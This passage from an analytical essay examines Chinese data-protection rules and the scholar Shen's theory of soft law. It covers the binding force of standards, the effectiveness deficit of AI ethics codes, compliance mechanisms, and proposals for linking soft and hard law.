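Hard law now covers more duties and carries heavier penalties. In 2020, a company could treat audits, impact assessments and separate consent as good practice, and the maximum fines for mishandling personal information were usually much lower. China Briefing describes the draft on large handlers as a move away from "a more self-directed compliance model". Even the rules that make compliance easier for small organisations are binding and limit the relief.

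On the opposing reading, more statutes create more demand for standards. Ding (2024), in *The Making of Data Security Law in China*, describes the Data Security Law as a basic law that contains many clauses of principle and depends on other rules to solve particular problems. Those rules can take years. The Cyberspace Administration published draft network data regulations in November 2021, and the final version took effect more than three years later. Companies needed guidance in the meantime, and a standards committee could supply it faster.

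Recent output fits this account. Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录 2026年1月* (2026), a monthly list of new rules, includes the draft rules on apps and six practice guides from the same standards committee. The guides, some of them drafts, all date from the first two weeks of January. Several concern artificial intelligence, so not all of them can be attributed to the data statutes. The firm's *新法规目录 2026年2月* (2026) lists a guide on labelling network data that the committee issued in February. The August draft on large handlers then encouraged companies to use data labels but did not mention the guide.

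The number of guides is weak evidence by itself, because the committee was already writing standards before 2021 and a published guide may have few followers. Anonymisation is a stronger example, because the statute created a legal boundary that engineers cannot apply without technical detail. On this evidence, both readings are partly right. Companies are less free to decide whether to protect data, and standards do more to determine how they protect it. Many of those standards now support a statutory duty, so there is less room for purely voluntary rules even though the number of soft documents has grown.

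Enforcement against apps shows the same mixture. On 20 September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration named 30 apps. Xinhua's *中央网信办通报30款App个人信息收集使用问题* (2026) reports that four had forced users to grant unnecessary permissions or asked for them too often, and that 11 had no effective way to delete an account. The operators had 15 working days to fix the problems before regulators checked the apps again and decided on penalties. Shen had argued in the context of social credit that agencies need a legal basis for measures that damage reputations. Article 61 of the Personal Information Protection Law now provides for the publication of evaluation results by regulators, and Article 67 provides for them to publicise violations.

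A further notice in October named 35 apps, including one that had collected information such as location, contacts or text messages in situations unrelated to its service. *35款违规收集使用个人信息APP遭通报，信美相互在列* (Yang Liang, 2026) reported that the notice cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the network data regulations and the agencies' 2019 method for identifying violations. The notice did not name the Specification. Regulators were still using the 2019 method nearly five years after the Personal Information Protection Law took effect.

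## Shen's later work, 2022 to 2026: what counts as soft law and when it is followed

When a statute gives a voluntary standard legal consequences, it is hard to say whether the standard is still soft law. Shen examined this boundary of soft law in articles published in 2022 and 2023. In a 2024 article, the latest known, Shen asked why people so often ignore soft law, using AI ethics codes as the test case.

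### Persuasion as the basis of validity

The 2022 article, *论软法的有效性与说服力* ("On the Validity and Persuasiveness of Soft Law"), concerns validity, meaning that people ought to follow a rule. Restating the argument in 2024, Shen holds that soft law binds by persuasion and sets two conditions for validity. The rule must not conflict with hard law or its principles and spirit, and it must roughly match what the community understands and expects of a better "public good". Such a rule is valid even though nobody can punish a breach. How strongly it persuades depends on the authority of the body that wrote it, how widely people accept its idea of the public good, and how much discussion went into the drafting.

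A car industry case that Shen does not discuss shows how the first condition works. In *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, an article on improving the soft-law governance of AI, Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui (2024) describe a pledge that sixteen carmakers, including BYD and Tesla, signed in July 2023. The signatories promised, among other things, not to disrupt the market with "abnormal prices". After members of the public questioned whether this clause was legal, the industry association deleted it as contrary to the spirit of the Anti-Monopoly Law. On Shen's test the clause was never valid, even if the companies signed it willingly.

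The second condition is harder to apply to data because users and platforms may disagree about what the public good requires. Open drafting would give some evidence of agreement. But Zeng and colleagues report that Chinese standards bodies usually settle a text among industry contacts and ask for public comment only once it is finished, which leaves small companies with little say. Those companies then have less reason to find the standard persuasive.

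In *Soft Law and the Normalized State Governance*, Zhang Yan makes a more basic criticism, arguing that the field's definitions confuse a rule's validity with its binding force. Zhang places the core of soft law in regularity, meaning that people ordinarily act in line with the rule. Shen's phrase for soft law's validity, "persuasive binding force", does mix validity with binding force, but Shen avoids the worst of the confusion by treating effectiveness, the degree to which people follow a rule, as a separate question.

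Shen does not completely separate validity from practical effect, however. He accepts that the usual definition of soft law includes some practical effect, and that a rule with neither effect nor the attributes of hard law can hardly be called soft law. A new privacy code could therefore be valid on the day an association publishes it, but become soft law in the full sense only when companies start to follow it.

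### Rules that are neither soft nor hard

Shen (2023), in *Autonomy, State Coercion, and Soft Law*, argues that each of the two tests mainstream Chinese theory used to identify soft law sets its boundaries incorrectly. Under the autonomy test, every rule made by a non-state body is soft law. Under the state-coercion test, so are the flexible provisions of state law that carry no sanction.

Shen argues that where the state has a monopoly on legitimate violence, an organisation's power to govern itself does not include any "social coercion" of its own. Suppose a trade association fines a member for selling customer data, and the member refuses to pay. The association cannot seize the money and has to go to court, so the fine was backed by state coercion from the start. Shen concludes that many organisations' rules are valid because a higher legal norm authorises them, and that the state ultimately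 guarantees their implementation. These rules therefore fall between hard law and what Shen calls typical soft law.

The argument conflicts with part of Luo and Song's theory, which treated pressure from an organisation as a separate reason for obeying. It would also change the classification of many data rules. The table applies Shen's argument to four of these rules, but the classifications are not Shen's own.

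| Rule | What stands behind it | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| A company's published privacy principles | Its reputation, unless it also writes them into a contract | Typical soft law |
| The Personal Information Security Specification | No general duty to follow it, though regulators apply similar tests | Soft law under official pressure |
| A large app store's privacy rules for developers | A contract that courts can enforce, and a statutory duty to have such rules | Neither soft nor hard |
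| GB/T 22239, the baseline standard for system security | Article 27 of the Data Security Law, with fines for breach | Neither, and close to hard |

Shen's argument fits an association collecting a fine better than it fits a platform that controls access to a market, such as an app store. A store can punish the developer of a photo app by deleting the listing, without going to court. The state still supports the store's power, since it would uphold the contract if the developer sued. But the developer loses its customers long before any judge is involved, and "social coercion" seems a fair description of that.

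It is also unclear how remote the state's coercion can be before it stops mattering. Courts can enforce almost any contract, and even the Specification could count in a lawsuit. If any such connection is enough, hardly any soft law is left. The middle category is most useful where the link is specific, as when a statute requires the rule or sets a fine for ignoring it.

Zeng and colleagues count rules that non-state bodies make for their members as soft law, even if the penalties include expulsion. But they object to calling a statute's vaguer clauses soft, because they treat the whole of a document as hard law if a state body made it and the state can enforce it. They would therefore class the Data Security Law's instruction to industry associations to write codes as hard law, even though it carries no fine, whereas Luo and Song's scheme would class it as soft.

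### How much the ethics codes achieved

AI ethics codes are a hard test for soft law because most set out broad values and few include any means of enforcement. They also overlap with data governance. China has no single AI statute, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains, and its data laws apply to AI systems that process personal information or important data.

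Shen describes an "effectiveness deficit", in which organisations put a great deal of work into writing and promoting the codes but got little compliance. The evidence available in 2024 was already several years old. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, found in 2019 that most of the 83 guidelines it had collected came from industry. By April 2020 its inventory held more than 160, of which only 10 had enforcement mechanisms. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had compared 84 documents and found eleven broad principles, none of which appeared in every document. Even the requirements differed between documents that used the same word, such as "transparency".

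Shen also relies on an experiment from North Carolina State University. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven multiple-choice questions, each about a short scenario requiring an ethical decision. They told one group to use the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, an international computing society, and showed the other group no code. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers of either the students or the professionals.

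These findings are narrower than the phrase "effectiveness deficit" suggests. The experiment tested whether reading a code changes answers on paper, not what happens when an employer builds the code into design reviews or promotions. The inventory recorded whether a guideline had an enforcement mechanism, but a company might follow a guideline without one. The count also depends on what qualifies. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2021 Arizona State University survey that identified 634 AI soft-law programmes and found that 60% listed no enforcement or implementation mechanism. The remaining 40% is a far larger share than AlgorithmWatch's 10 out of 160.

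Shen disputes the claim that the codes had almost no effect, for four reasons. First, Google has reported every year since 2018 on how it applies its AI principles, which at least exposes it to criticism. Second, developers have made progress on privacy, fairness and explainability, for instance with techniques that let a system learn from data while hiding individuals' details. Third, researchers have turned general values into practical tools. A team led by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru designed a standard datasheet for AI training data, which records why a dataset was created, what it contains, and how it was collected and processed. Microsoft, Google and IBM began trying it internally. Fourth, he argues that persuasion takes time, and that the spread of the codes since 2016 shows a moral consensus forming.

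The datasheet is the best of these replies, because an outsider can check whether a dataset has one. Google's reports are weaker evidence. Shen concedes that nobody had independently and fully assessed them, and that observers credited staff protests rather than the principles for Google's decision to stop analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. In February 2025 Google removed from its principles the pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Shen calls the growing consensus a "promotion effect" and does not count it as compliance.

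### Seven causes and five reasons to persist

Shen gives seven causes for the deficit:

1. Nobody can enforce the codes, which depend on companies choosing to adopt them.
2. They are abstract, and none goes into technical detail.
3. They come from many bodies and overlap, so developers struggle to work out what to follow.
4. Companies have little reason to comply when speed brings profit and ethical checks cost time.
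5. Compliance can depend on earlier violations, because privacy-protecting systems may need large amounts of data that companies gathered intrusively.
6. Business, science and industry each run by their own logic, which ethics can influence only slightly. Shen borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's image of a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aircraft.
7. Governments and companies treat the advance of AI as inevitable, so they expect society to adapt to it.

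Shen calls the lack of enforcement the accepted root cause, but later uses the same term for the belief that AI's advance is inevitable. Better incentives could solve much of the problem if it is mainly one of enforcement, but governments that think slowing AI is futile may weaken those incentives too.

Most of the causes apply to data rules in a milder form. The Personal Information Security Specification is far more detailed than an ethics code, and a single committee manages it. But the profit motive is just as strong, since a company that collects more data than it needs may be able to sell more advertising.

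Shen nevertheless gives five reasons to keep soft law. Its makers can revise it quickly, whereas legislation falls behind technology, as the US Office of Technology Assessment noted as early as 1986. It can be tailored to particular technologies, which is useful because algorithms can do very different kinds of harm, such as cutting disabled patients' care in Arkansas or recommending conspiracy videos. It allows companies, officials and engineers to experiment together. Wide agreement on a rule puts pressure on those who reject it. Soft law can also work across borders without a treaty.

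Shen also lists some of these strengths as causes of failure. Having many codes allows experiment but confuses developers, and broad wording helps a code cross borders but makes it harder to apply. Shen's hope for growing international agreement now looks less secure. *International Practices and China's Reflections on Soft Law Governance*, a 2026 study of AI rules, found that international soft law was still multiplying but remained fragmented and competitive. The cross-border argument is weaker still for data, because China's binding rules control the main routes for sending personal information abroad.

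### What makes companies comply

Luo and Song give six reasons why people obey rules. Shen thinks that only incentives, social pressure and pressure from an organisation can explain how a new soft rule gains a following. Fear of the state applies to hard law. Agreement with a rule is a weak motive, because a company faces no penalty for ignoring soft law, and following it may bring costs that its rivals avoid. Habit cannot get a rule started, because it depends on many others already following the rule.

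Shen may dismiss the influence of other adopters too soon. *Why does Soft Law have any Power anyway?* (2016) explains the spread of standards by network effects. A standard becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it, so a few early adopters can lead many others to follow. A common format for recording users' consent would work this way, because companies that adopted it could exchange records with each other. The effect is much weaker for a rule that companies should collect less data.

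Shen proposes six types of mechanism to encourage compliance. The last column of the table adds counterparts from Chinese data governance that are not in Shen's article.

| Mechanism | Shen's examples | Counterpart in data rules |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Independent watchdogs, company ethics teams, research groups | The standards committee TC260 and the outside supervisory bodies required of large platforms |
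| Pressure | Press criticism, staff protests, monitoring | Public naming of apps |
| Incentives | Certificates, awards, purchasing, partnerships, research funding, lighter regulation | Certified small organisations may skip audits |
| Technical methods | Datasheets, and ECCOLA, a Finnish method for adding ethical checks to each stage of software development | Draft guides on anonymising personal information |
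| Benchmarks | Separate ethical concerns for six kinds of care robot | Limits on what each function of an app may collect |
| Interaction with hard law | Regulators treating a broken public promise as deception | Statutory security duties tied to national standards |

Technical methods and benchmarks carry over most easily. An engineer can act on an instruction to keep the friend finder separate from photo editing, but not on an instruction to respect human dignity. Shen notes that rules that are already detailed may not need further benchmarks, and the Specification is approaching that level of detail.

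Public pressure is less dependable. Shen says it needs open media, consumers who care about compliance, and a market where they can choose a compliant product. A user can easily replace a photo editor, but not the messaging app that all their friends use. Shen's examples of open confrontation all come from the United States. In 2019, for instance, thousands of Google employees protested against the membership of a new AI ethics council, and the company dissolved the council after little more than a week. Shen acknowledges that such protest depends on how much institutional and cultural room employees have.

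Shen points out that governments may go easy on an industry they want to promote, and that companies may set up ethics teams for show. Google dismissed Gebru in 2020 over a paper criticising large language models, which Shen takes as a sign that such teams may have little independence. The oversight committees China now proposes for large platforms would face a similar risk.

Shen sees government purchasing as the most direct incentive, since a certificate improves a supplier's reputation but doesn't necessarily bring sales. For example, a city government could buy software only from suppliers with a privacy certificate. No supplier would have to obtain one, but those that depended on public contracts would have little choice. The incentive works because the state is a large customer, so it reintroduces state power, though without a penalty.

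The link with hard law is probably the strongest mechanism. Shen writes that California put the Asilomar principles, a set of AI guidelines from 2017, into state legislation, but the legislature only endorsed them in a 2018 resolution, which created no duties for developers. The US Federal Trade Commission is a better example because it can act against a company for breaking its public ethical commitments. Shen accepts that once hard law absorbs a code in this way, the code is no longer purely soft.

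Shen's general answer is that for soft law to be followed, shared values need the support of economic self-interest, and a rule's merits need outside pressure. Persuasion therefore plays a smaller part than it did in Shen's 2022 account. It still explains why a company ought to follow a privacy standard, but whether the company does so depends largely on costs and benefits.

### Proposals for joining soft and hard law

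Zeng and colleagues make the most detailed proposals for China. They cite Shen's 2020 article on data governance to support the view that soft law can hardly work without hard law as its foundation. Their survey of Chinese practice gives this view some support. Megvii, Tencent and Alibaba had set up ethics committees, but Zeng and colleagues found no published review cases or transparency reports from any of them. One internet industry association had issued dozens of pledges and initiatives, but companies rarely told it that these had been useful.

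Zeng and colleagues recommend that legislators turn mature soft law into hard law and adopt the terms and technical measures of existing national standards. In one of their examples, rules on car data issued in 2021 treat heart rhythm as biometric information, while the national standards on biometrics do not. Aligning the two would make compliance simpler. But lawmakers may have good reason to define a protected category more widely than engineers do, and Zeng and colleagues also complain that a narrow group drafts the standards. If a statute adopts such a standard before more people can take part in the drafting, that group's choices become legally binding.

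Zeng and colleagues also propose that associations, companies and standards bodies file their soft rules with regulators, who would review them and have unlawful ones corrected or withdrawn. Such a review could have caught the carmakers' pricing clause before anyone signed it. But it would slow down rules whose main advantage is speed, and companies might read a regulator's silence as approval. Zeng and colleagues also warn regulators against using soft law to avoid legislative procedure. Their other proposals, including outside audits, certification and reduced penalties for companies that comply, closely match Shen's incentives.

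*International Practices and China's Reflections on Soft Law Governance* also recommends combining soft and hard law in a "dynamic" way that gives equal weight to development and security. This recommendation doesn't settle when a soft rule should become binding. Shen's work suggests one answer for data, which is to make a rule binding where companies profit from ignoring it and users cannot easily leave. In those cases, neither self-interest nor public pressure will do much to make companies comply.

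The Chinese government has since moved AI ethics towards the middle ground between soft and hard law. An early draft of its measures, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, promoted risk monitoring, assessment, certification and advice, with extra support for smaller companies. The final version, out by May 2026, covers both ethical review and these services. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes this as turning ethics from a compliance threshold into a capability that companies can buy from outside. Several of Shen's mechanisms appear in the measures, although there is no sign that the drafters took them from Shen. Outsourcing could help a small developer with no ethics staff, but the reviewer would depend on the developer's fees.
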